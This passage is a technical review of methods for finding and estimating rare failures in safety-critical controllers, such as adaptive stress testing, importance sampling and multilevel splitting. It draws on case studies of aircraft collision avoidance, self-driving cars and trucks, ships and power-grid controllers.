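Tests designed by hand cover only the combinations of stressors people have chosen. An automated search can also try combinations nobody thought of, as long as the simulator can produce them. In adversarial search, a program called the adversary controls the stressors and looks for conditions in which the controller fails.

The most developed version is adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that probability matters because almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's lane too late for anyone to react, and engineers learn little from a search that keeps finding this.

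### How adaptive stress testing works

The adversary plays through the same situation thousands of times:

1. It resets the simulator to a fixed starting state.
2. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a failed line.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance and the controller responds. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run has come to one.
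4. The run ends at a failure or at a time limit. The adversary adds up its score and uses it to choose better disturbances next time.

The simulator is a black box, so the adversary needs only these outputs and no knowledge of how the simulator or the controller works. This suits learned controllers, since even the developers of a neural network often can't explain why it chose an action.

If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulator, the adversary's aim is to

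maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

The product is the probability of the whole path. Reinforcement learning maximises sums rather than products, so the reward uses logarithms:

- ln p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance along the way
- a fixed reward, often zero, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is how far it was from one.

For example, a run has three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 and ends in a failure. It scores −0.7 − 2.3 − 1.6 = −4.6, the logarithm of the path's probability, 0.01. A run with three ordinary disturbances, each with probability 0.9, scores −0.3 for them, but if it ends 40 metres from a collision, a penalty of 40 lowers its score to −40.3.

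The penalty has to be large enough that a near miss never outscores a real failure. If the second run had ended 2 metres from a collision, it would have scored −2.3, higher than the real failure, and the adversary would have learned to cause near misses. Researchers testing driverless cars have therefore added a fixed penalty of 10,000 for any run without a collision. For a power grid, d could be the generation left in reserve or the gap between the busiest line's load and its limit.

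### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. At each point in the tree, it picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average score of runs that took this branch, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search took this branch, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for branches that the search has seldom tried, so it doesn't settle too early on the first promising one.

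The tested software was a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the adversary chose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it.

However, one seed fixes every disturbance in that step. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, found this awkward with two pedestrians, because the search could not improve one's movements without changing the other's. The same problem would arise with a line failure and a surge in demand. As an alternative, they used deep reinforcement learning, with a neural network that sets the average and spread of each disturbance separately.

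In two of three scenarios at a simulated pedestrian crossing, deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, and in the third it needed 43%. The collisions it found were also more probable in all three. Part of the difference comes from how the steps were counted, because the tree search figures are the average for one run multiplied by 100 to allow for repeats. Without that multiplication, tree search needed far fewer steps in the third scenario.

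### From aircraft to driverless cars

Adaptive stress testing began with aircraft. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their adversary controlled how pilots flew when the pilots were not following an instruction. A test counted as a failure if two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

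The search found such failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. With the same computing time, random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none. Few of the failures had a single cause. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, while also turning towards each other.

One of the three-aircraft failures could not have occurred with two. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which will climb and which will descend. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages and get the same instruction, so they approach each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem, but it shows that a search can reveal faults in how working parts interact.

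Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters that one system handled and the other did not. Among 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 from which only ACAS X failed and 22 from which only its predecessor did. After retraining a controller, engineers could use the same method to find emergencies that the old version survives and the new one does not.

Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving program against an adversary that controlled both the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. The most useful result was a collision with a pedestrian who did almost nothing unusual. The program ignored people until they stepped off the kerb, which left it too little time to brake. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions gave engineers no reason to change the car.

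### Why the wrong failure can come first

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by probability, so the ranking depends on the disturbance model, the part of the simulator that supplies p(xₜ | sₜ). This dependence is the method's greatest weakness when testing compound emergencies.

Stressors A and B from earlier each occur on 1% of days and coincide on 3 days in 1,000. Suppose the controller survives either alone but fails when both occur. A third stressor, C, occurs on 1 day in 1,000 and causes a failure by itself.

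| Path to failure | Score if the model treats A and B as independent | Score with the true link |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | ln 0.0001 = −9.2 | ln 0.003 = −5.8 |
| C alone | ln 0.001 = −6.9 | ln 0.001 = −6.9 |

With the independent model, the search returns C. With the true link, the pair ranks first because it is three times as likely as C. An engineer using the wrong model would fix C and might stop there, believing the most likely failure was gone.

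A rough estimate of the link between A and B is enough here, because the pair comes first whenever B occurs on more than 10% of the days when A does.

The formula allows stressors to depend on each other, because each probability can depend on the current state. Once A has occurred, the model can assign B a probability of 0.3, and the path correctly scores ln 0.01 + ln 0.3 = −5.8. But researchers have to build that dependence into the model, and they often don't. Koren and colleagues drew each pedestrian's movements and each sensor error independently. A 2026 study of self-driving trucks drew errors in two directions independently, although fog or a dirty lens could affect both.

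Treating time steps as independent causes a similar problem. A frozen sensor may give false readings for an hour, or 12 five-minute steps. If each reading has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being false, the path scores 12 × −4.6 = −55. If the model lets the sensor stay frozen, the score is only a little below −4.6. A search that uses the independent model will hardly ever return a long-lasting fault.

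A good remedy is to let the adversary choose causes instead of separate stressors. For Texas, it could choose each day's temperature and the simulator would compute the resulting stressors, so the adversary would be penalized for the cold only once. For robotaxis, it could choose which district loses power. The adversary still can't find a link that the simulator lacks, such as the effect of load shedding on the gas supply.

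### The likeliest path and the likeliest kind of failure

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure puts an upper limit on how likely any other failure can be. This is true of single paths to failure but not of kinds of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, with probability 1 in 1,000, and another can happen in 50 slightly different ways, each with probability 1 in 10,000. The second kind is five times as likely, but a search for the most likely path returns the first.

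Compound emergencies are especially likely to have many paths to failure, because two stressors can coincide with many different delays and severities. Adding up the probabilities of all these paths requires the methods for estimating how often a controller fails. The more immediate problem for a search is that an optimiser tends to return many versions of one failure and miss the rest.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used an adversary to search for failures at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 of the best failures it found, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. They then gave the adversary a bonus for failures unlike those it had already found, and measured the difference as the average distance between the paths people and cars took.

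| Type of failure | Standard search | Search with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to the pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Adding the bonus raised the number of instructive failures from zero to ten. Distance between paths would be a poor measure for a grid, because the same line failing five minutes later could count as a new failure. Testers could instead reward failures that involve a different set of stressors.

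### Sampling many failures

Another way to get variety is to draw failures at random in proportion to their probability. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. The method runs the system under random disturbances, keeps those that came closest to causing failure, trains the model on them and uses it to generate new ones. Each round sets a stricter threshold, until most of the remaining disturbances cause failures.

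Their simplest test problem has two normally distributed stressors. A failure occurs only when the first is at least three standard deviations above or below average and the second is at least three above. An optimiser tends to find only one of these two failure regions, while the diffusion model learns both. The regions are equally likely here because the stressors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the region where both stressors are high would be about 40 times as likely as before, and the other would almost disappear. A method that finds varied failures therefore still needs a realistic disturbance model.

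Simpler sampling methods can also misrepresent how common each kind of failure is. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst runs so far. In one scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it produced too few failures of some common kinds and far too many of a rare one.

### Commercial trucks and ships in 2026

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple academic driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used them to test the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics, which supported the work. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

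| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The costs exclude training, which cost about $11 for adaptive stress testing and $16 for diffusion sampling at the same hourly rate. Random simulation cost about $31 and found no failures.

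The 94.6% is not very informative about the truck, because adaptive stress testing kept finding much the same pattern of errors. Those errors were far less probable than the ones diffusion sampling produced, and some of them did nothing to cause the collision. Nine varied and fairly plausible collisions may be more useful to an engineer than 284 versions of an implausible one.

Warner and colleagues also made a large set of failures easier to understand by grouping similar error patterns and reducing each group to one typical pattern. Replaying the three typical patterns reproduced collisions in every scenario they tried. Grouping failures by the stressors involved could help grid engineers in the same way, since a few pairs of stressors might account for hundreds of blackouts.

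*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision-avoidance system with an adversary that steers two other ships at once. An earlier version that steered one ship found only near misses. The new version caused collisions in an average of 67% of the same 100 traffic situations it had trained on. The second ship probably helped, but the researchers also changed the reward and the learning method, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

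To keep the ships' movements believable, each ship could choose at most five new waypoints, could turn by no more than 30 degrees at a time and could not head back the way it came. A penalty also discouraged sudden changes of course. These rules exclude absurd manoeuvres, but the reward also steers the ships towards an interception, so the collisions are not ranked by how likely they would be in real traffic.

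### Failures that nobody could have prevented

A search for any failure will find many that no controller could have avoided. Corso and colleagues addressed this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for how far apart road users should keep and how they should respond when they get too close. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run. The car was not at fault in most collisions found with the standard reward, but in those found with the rule-based reward it had always broken the rules at some point, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

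A car can obey every rule, and so not be to blame, but still miss a chance to prevent a collision. Warner and colleagues instead used a physical test, counting a collision as unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared to prevent it. This excluded four of the nine collisions from diffusion sampling as unavoidable.

Grid researchers can remove some unavoidable failures in advance by barring the adversary from disconnecting any line whose loss causes an immediate blackout. This doesn't work for combinations, because two lines may each be safe to lose alone even though no controller could cope with losing both. So for every combined failure the search returns, a tester has to establish separately whether any controller could have survived it.

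### Learned opponents on power grids

Adversaries in grid research usually try to do as much harm as they can without a disturbance model, within fixed limits such as attacking only one line at a time from a short list.

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary against controllers that had won Grid2Op competitions. The adversary could disconnect one power line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and its reward was the negative of the controller's. Each scenario lasted up to 864 steps, or three days.

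The winner of one 2020 competition completed every scenario when nothing attacked it. Random attacks caused a blackout after 104 steps on average, and the learned adversary caused one after seven. In most of the study's runs with the learned adversary, losing a single line was enough to cause a blackout. These controllers therefore had serious weaknesses that would show up even without testing a compound emergency.

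The attacks also changed which controller looked best. Without attacks, a controller from KAIST, a South Korean university, scored 47.9 and one from Nanyang scored 2.7. Under attack by an adversary trained against the KAIST controller, KAIST's scored −81.7 and Nanyang's scored −64.9. The adversary's training may explain part of the reversal, but KAIST's controller also scored lower than Nanyang's when the adversary was trained against a third controller.

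That third controller was weak, so training against it produced a weak adversary. The KAIST controller ran for 444 steps against this adversary, compared with 18 against the one trained on the KAIST controller itself.

### Training against attacks

The same adversary can help improve a controller. In adversarial training, the controller learns while the adversary attacks it, so it meets more difficult situations than ordinary runs contain. Pan, Lee and colleagues gave the KAIST controller extra training against different kinds of attack. The table shows how many of the 864 steps it then survived on average.

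| Attack during the test | No attacks in training | Random attacks in training | Learned adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 746 | 864 |
| Random line | 65 | 102 | 308 |
| Random, favouring busy lines | 44 | 141 | 419 |
| Learned adversary | 46 | 24 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary helped the controller under every kind of attack, and also when there was no attack. Training against random attacks gave no protection against the learned adversary. Under attack by the learned adversary, even the best version survived only about 28 hours of the three days. The researchers postponed training a new adversary against the improved controller, a step that might reveal new weaknesses.

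RTE had already studied attacks at random times. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) compared three controllers from a competition with attacks and one from a competition without them. Each attack disconnected one power line for four hours, and there was at most one attack a day. The attacks lowered the scores of the first three controllers by 10 to 29 points and the score of the fourth by 39. This suggests that training with attacks worked, but the researchers note that one controller from the competition without attacks is too few for a firm conclusion.

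Another test measured how well each controller had prepared for the loss of a line. At every step, it simulated losing each of the ten lines that could be attacked and checked for overloads before the controller could respond. One of the three controllers was clearly better prepared than the others, which did about as well as a simple program that only reconnects lines. Their good scores therefore probably came from reacting quickly after each loss.

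Neither study measured whether training against single attacks helps when several lines fail together. A controller that has learned to leave spare capacity on every line should do better after any loss, including a double one, but one that relies on reacting may not, because Grid2Op by default lets it act on only one substation per step.

The experiment would be simple because RTE's design already has a setting for the number of lines per attack, which the researchers fixed at one. Setting it to two only during testing would show whether the benefit carries over to double losses. An adversary free to choose any pair would probably pick the two most important lines on the grid, even if they were 300 kilometres apart. To make the double losses realistic, testers could instead let it choose a storm's path and disconnect the lines underneath.

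### When the search finds nothing

If an adversary finds no failure, one may still exist. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or whether the search had missed a failure. Results also depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how quickly the adversary changes its behaviour. In Warner and colleagues' trials, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 96% of runs at one learning rate and 3% at another.

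An adversary trained on an old version of a controller can make an updated version look safer than it is. When Sitorus and colleagues changed their ship's system to avoid other ships by turning left instead of right, collisions fell from 68% of situations to 19%. But after the adversary had trained on both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of situations, so most of the apparent improvement had come from the adversary's unfamiliarity with the update.

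Retraining after every update can take a lot of computing time. Each training run for the ships took about five days on 64 processor cores. Simplified grid simulators are much faster. Delecki and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 runs per problem, which would take about a minute and a half at the speed measured for the PowerZooJax suite. A search could start in a simplified simulator and pass its worst findings to a slower, more realistic one.

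Testers can also check the search by planting a fault. They could alter a copy of the controller so that it fails only when two particular stressors coincide, then see whether the adversary finds the pair. If the adversary misses it, a search that finds no failures in the real controller is weak evidence of safety.

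## Estimating how often a controller would fail

An adversary may discover that a controller fails when a cold front and a line failure coincide, but engineers also need to know whether to expect this once a year or once in a thousand years. The simplest way to estimate this is to draw scenarios at random according to their real frequencies, run the controller on each and count the failures. Rare failures take so many runs to observe that researchers have developed two shortcuts, importance sampling and multilevel splitting. All three methods rely on assumed frequencies for the stressors, so if those are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

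### The cost of plain simulation

If a controller fails in a fraction p of scenarios and a tester runs n of them, the typical relative error of the estimate is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million runs contain about 100 failures, and the typical error (one standard deviation) is 10% of the true rate. The estimate therefore falls within 10% of the true rate about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 95% of the time takes nearly four million runs.

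A simplified grid simulator could complete a million day-long runs in about 15 minutes, at the speed Pan and colleagues measured for PowerZooJax. Detailed simulators are far too slow for that many runs. In *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) put the computing time for a detailed simulation of the western American grid at about half a minute per simulated second, even for a reduced model with 240 nodes. At that rate, a million ten-second runs would take over nine years. Rarer failures require a lot of computing even in a toy simulator. Using plain simulation, Delecki and colleagues needed two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core, to collect about a thousand failures of a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts.

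Often a tester sees no failures at all. The true rate could then still be as high as the p for which n clean runs in a row have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n independent random runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Warner and colleagues saw no truck collisions in 2,000 random simulations, which only shows that the collision rate was below about 1 in 670 for that scenario and error model. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

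The bound applies only to scenarios drawn at random with realistic frequencies. Passing 190 hand-designed tests, one for each pair of 20 stressors, does not show that a controller fails less than 3/190 of the time, because nobody knows how often the tested conditions occur.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimated failure rate is

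(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Stressors A and B from earlier each occur on 1% of days and coincide on 3 days in 1,000. Suppose a controller fails on 1 in 30 of the days when both occur, and on no other days. Its true failure rate is 0.003/30, or 1 day in 10,000.

- The tester includes both stressors in half of the runs instead of 0.3% of them, so each failure gets a weight of 0.003/0.5 = 0.006.
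- Out of 6,000 runs, 3,000 have both stressors and about 100 of these fail.
- The estimate is (100 × 0.006)/6,000 = 0.0001.

The typical error is about 10%, which plain simulation would need a million runs to match.

The ideal q would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this q requires already knowing the failure rate, so testers can only approximate it, for example with the cross-entropy method described earlier.

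### A second kind of failure that the sampling misses

Importance sampling can go badly wrong if q favours one kind of failure and nearly excludes another. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that the resulting estimate can be much too low while appearing precise. A case like theirs needs only one stressor. Suppose electricity demand is normally distributed and a controller fails in two situations:

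- Demand is at least 3 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of 0.135%.
- Demand is at least 2.5 standard deviations below average, when the grid has more solar power than it can use. This has a probability of 0.62%.

The tester knows only about the first and draws demand from a normal distribution centred 3 standard deviations above average. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 0.135%, with an apparent error of about 2%, but the true rate is 0.76%, more than five times as high.

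More runs are unlikely to reveal the mistake. The chance that any of the 10,000 runs has low enough demand is about 1 in 5,000. If one did, its weight would be more than 160,000 and would push the estimated probability above 16. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this would at least alert the tester that the estimate was wrong.

A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distribution. In this example, those 1,000 runs would include about six failures from low demand, and no weight could exceed 10. The precaution works for common failures that the tester has overlooked, but 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that some regions are so rare that missing them doesn't harm the estimate.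 However, a tester can't know how rare a region is before finding it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting suits failures that develop in stages. The tester chooses a measure of how close the system is to failing and sets several levels along the way. For a winter emergency like the one in Texas, these could be:

1. The reserve falls below 5,000 MW.
2. The reserve falls below 2,300 MW.
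3. Load shedding begins.
4. The frequency stays too low for nine minutes, and power plants disconnect.

Suppose one run in ten gets from each level to the next. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. The simulator saves its complete state each time a run does so. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from these saved states, with fresh random numbers, and about 100 of them reach the second level. After four rounds, the estimated failure rate is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000. This estimate takes 4,000 runs, each covering only part of the emergency.

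López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give an approximate formula for the relative error:

√(Σ (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM)),

where pₖ is the chance of passing stage k and M is the number of runs per stage. Here it is √(4 × 9/1,000), or 19%. With 4,000 plain runs, there would be a two in three chance of seeing no failure at all. Reducing the error to 10% takes 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in total.

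The formula does not account for the shared history of runs copied from the same saved state. If all the runs in the last round descend from three of the original 1,000, they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate runs would. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can also underestimate a failure rate without any visible sign of trouble. A poor measure of progress could cause this. In Texas, a tester who ranked runs only by the current reserve might drop those in which gas was running short but the power plants had not yet stopped.

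López and Azarbahram tested splitting on a simple model of a wireless network in which delays build up under stress. They counted a failure when the delay stayed above a limit for five seconds. They gave splitting and plain simulation the same computing budget, enough for about 4,170 complete runs. The smallest nonzero estimate possible with plain simulation was about 1 in 4,170, while splitting could reach about 1 in 100 million. Estimates that small are rough because each stage normally stopped after 20 successes. By their formulas, this means a typical error of up to about 45% over four stages and an average overestimate of up to about 20%.

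Engineers could also use the saved states to compare two grid controllers, starting both from hundreds of moments when the reserve had just fallen below 2,300 MW. López and Azarbahram compared several recovery policies this way, restarting the network from the moment it first got into serious trouble. The separate stage probabilities would also show whether a controller is bad at avoiding trouble or at getting out of it.

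### Which method suits a compound emergency

Splitting is the better choice for an emergency that builds up over hours, because the tester can restart the simulation from intermediate states. It also doesn't require the tester to choose q, an advantage that *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) stresses for power generation. But the simulator must be able to stop and resume, and the saved state must include the controller's memory. Some randomness must also remain after the restart. If the tester fixes the whole week's weather in advance, the copies can differ only in what the equipment does, so splitting cannot turn a mild week into a severe one.

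Importance sampling is better than splitting for stressors that arrive together without warning. The San Francisco blackout, for example, had no gradual build-up for splitting to use. A tester could sample large power cuts more often than they occur, correct for this with weights, and then use splitting to follow the queue for remote helpers as it grows. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) proposed combining the two methods for cascading failures on power grids.

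Both methods become harder to use as the number of random quantities grows. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving software, practitioners already use subset simulation, a form of splitting, and regard scenarios with many variables as its main limitation.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Research on driving has produced the best-known estimates. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a two-kilometre stretch of California highway with the tested car and five others. They trained models of human drivers on recordings of real traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to make dangerous behaviour more common. Under the distribution this method learned, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove faster. Sampling from this distribution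 produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

Counting the runs needed to learn the distribution makes the saving smaller. For one controller, 100,000 runs with the learned distribution put the rate of the rarest events at 20 per million, give or take 9, while 100,000 plain simulation runs gave 20, give or take 14. But learning the distribution had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 plain runs would have reduced the error to about 5. For a second controller, which drove using a camera, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the method did save effort.

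Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of testing needed much further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their simulations, the surrounding cars usually drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous. Most moments on a road involve no danger, and the network learns nothing from them, so the researchers removed them from its training data.

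| Simulated road | Plain runs needed | Runs needed with the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |

Both cases are more than 2,000 times faster, not counting training. On the highway, the tested car crashed in about 1 in 300 of the altered runs, compared with about 1 in 6 million ordinary ones, so each crash in the altered runs counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. The same network also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving program without retraining. This is an advantage over an adversary that only searches for failures, because the weights correct for an imperfect choice of q as long as q covers the ways the new program can fail.

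In one version of their method, Feng and colleagues collected the training data with the same network they were training. The crash rate in the tests went up, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the real crash rate was too low. They could recognise the problem because they had run hundreds of millions of plain simulations for comparison. A tester who uses importance sampling because plain simulation would take too much computation can't make this comparison, and would have to try the method first on a more common failure.

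### Diffusion models that sample failures

Delecki and colleagues measured how many of the true failures found by plain simulation had a similar failure among those generated by their diffusion model, described earlier. Their hardest case was an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, with 1,200 random sensor errors per run.

| Method | True failures with a similar generated one |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 98% |
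| Cross-entropy method | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.2% |

Good coverage like this helps engineers avoid missing a whole kind of failure and lets them estimate each kind's share of failures, but it does not give the overall failure rate. About 69% of the diffusion model's F-16 runs ended in failure, compared with about 1 in 9,000 ordinary runs. Estimating the ordinary rate from the diffusion runs requires weights, which depend on how likely the diffusion model was to generate each disturbance. That probability is harder to compute for a diffusion model than for a simple distribution. Similarly, the truck in Warner and colleagues' study collided in 3.1% of diffusion runs, but that figure is not an estimate of how often such trucks crash.

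The real probabilities are often unknown as well. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that importance sampling needs an explicit model of how likely each disturbance is, which realistic test setups rarely have. Warner and colleagues avoided measuring their sensors' errors by using the largest errors that a safety requirement would allow. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That reasoning is weaker for combined errors, because two sensor errors can each stay within their limits but occur together far more often than in a simulation that draws them independently.

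### Power grids

Almada and colleagues applied importance sampling to a very common grid fault, in which one of a line's three phases touches the ground. Protective equipment disconnects that phase for a fraction of a second and then reconnects it. Occasionally the disturbance travels through the grid and leaves a distant line or transformer overloaded. The researchers fitted a fast, simplified model to detailed simulations, then used the cross-entropy method to concentrate on the most dangerous of 329 lines where the fault could occur. They produced a table of the probability that each fault causes a lasting overload on each other line or transformer. Grid operators could use it to decide which cases need a detailed simulation.

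This is close to what testers of grid controllers need, but each simulation starts with a single fault, so none contains a compound emergency, and none includes a learned controller. The simulations also last ten seconds, while a controller in Grid2Op acts once every five minutes. None of these studies estimates how often a learned grid controller would fail in a compound emergency.

The simplified model also adds its own error. Almada and colleagues report the difference between the simplified and detailed models separately from the random sampling error. Testers should do the same, because running the simplified model more times reduces only the sampling error.

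### When the assumed link is wrong

All the estimates so far depend on p(x), including how strongly it links the stressors. For the controller that fails on one in 30 of the days when A and B coincide, assuming that A and B are independent makes the estimated failure rate 30 times too low. Even a billion runs would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate more precise.

| Share of A's days on which B also occurs | Estimated time between failures |
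|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 820 years |
| 10% | 82 years |
| 30% | 27 years |
| 50% | 16 years |

Failures that need only one of the stressors do not depend on the link between them, so including these failures makes the error in the total rate smaller. If the same controller also failed on 1 day in 50,000 for an unrelated reason, assuming independence would make the estimated total rate about five times too low instead of 30. The error can be much larger when a failure needs more stressors. Three independent stressors that each occur on 1% of days coincide on one day in a million, but if they always occurred together, they would coincide on one day in 100.

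Splitting has the same weakness, though less obviously. If a simulator halves the true probability of each of four stages, the final estimate is 16 times too low. A simulator that leaves out the feedback loop between gas and electricity could easily underestimate the probability of the later stages of a long freeze in this way.

With importance sampling, the tester can calculate every row of the table from one set of runs. The tester can reuse the 6,000 runs from the earlier example and change only the weight of each failure, from 0.006 at a 30% link to 0.002 at 10%. This works as long as the runs include the full range of severities. A strong common cause may also make both stressors more severe when they coincide, and the controller would then fail on more than one in 30 of those days.

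### One number, a range or none

Researchers and regulators disagree about what to publish. O'Kelly and colleagues favour estimating a single probability, which lets engineers rank failures by importance and avoids arguments about who was to blame for each crash. A company that wants to claim its cars drive more safely than average American drivers also needs such a figure to compare with those drivers' crash rate, which Feng and colleagues put at 1.9 per million miles. But O'Kelly and colleagues add that the probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate the underlying distribution from data. Even their own model drew the cars' starting positions and speeds independently of one another, although real drivers leave larger gaps at higher speeds.

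Arief and colleagues prefer to calculate upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. For the upper bound, they train a classifier to identify a region that contains every failure and some harmless scenarios, then estimate the probability that a scenario falls in that region. If the classifier is poor, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. This is guaranteed only if worse conditions never turn a failure into a success. A learned controller can violate that condition by failing during moderate outages but surviving severe ones.

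*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) likewise guarantees an upper bound on the failure rate, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples. All these guarantees depend on p(x) being correct. They cover chance error in the sampling or mistakes about where the failures lie, but a tester who wrongly assumed that the stressors were independent could obtain a guaranteed upper bound far below the true rate.

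NERC chose not to publish probabilities in its standard for extreme heat and cold. Omitting them avoids false precision, and is sensible when nobody can put even rough limits on how closely two stressors are linked. But it also leaves engineers with no way to decide whether to fix a failure that needs two rare stressors before a failure that needs a single, even rarer stressor. They will probably decide by guessing at the frequencies anyway, without writing the guesses down.

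For most compound emergencies, it seems best to give a range of failure rates, based on different assumptions about how strongly the stressors are linked. If grid operators believe that B occurs on 10% to 50% of the days when A does, the controller in the example would fail once every 16 to 82 years. A company could still choose a conveniently narrow range, so it should also publish how often the controller fails when both stressors are present, which is one time in 30 in the example. Anyone who disagrees about the link can then redo the calculation.

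Testers can also calculate how strong the link would have to be for the controller to miss its target. If the target is at most one failure in 50 years, this controller meets it only if B occurs on no more than about 16% of the days when A occurs. Experts who cannot agree on an exact percentage may still agree on whether it is above that limit.

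## Judging a controller that fails

Some compound emergencies would defeat any controller, so a failure rate means little by itself. If a grid controller fails to prevent a blackout in seven out of ten scenarios, the controller may be bad or the scenarios may have been hopeless. To find out which, testers can run an alternative on the same scenarios and compare the results. They also need to measure how bad each failure was and check that the simulator is realistic enough for the failures to matter.

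### What was achievable

Suppose an oracle, a program that knows the whole scenario in advance, survives six scenarios out of ten. The controller survives three of those six and none of the others. Its raw success rate is 30%, but it survived 50% of the scenarios known to be winnable. With only six such scenarios, its true rate on winnable scenarios could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, so testers should publish the counts along with the percentages.

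Oracle4Grid is an oracle for the Grid2Op simulator. It works as follows:

1. The tester supplies a list of basic actions, each of which rearranges one substation or disconnects one line.
2. The tool combines these actions, up to a chosen number at a time, into different layouts of the grid.
3. It simulates the scenario once for each layout and records the reward at every step.
4. It links the layouts that the rules allow a controller to switch between in one step.
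5. It finds the sequence of layouts with the highest total reward.
6. It replays that sequence under the full rules and warns the tester if the run ends early or earns less than expected.

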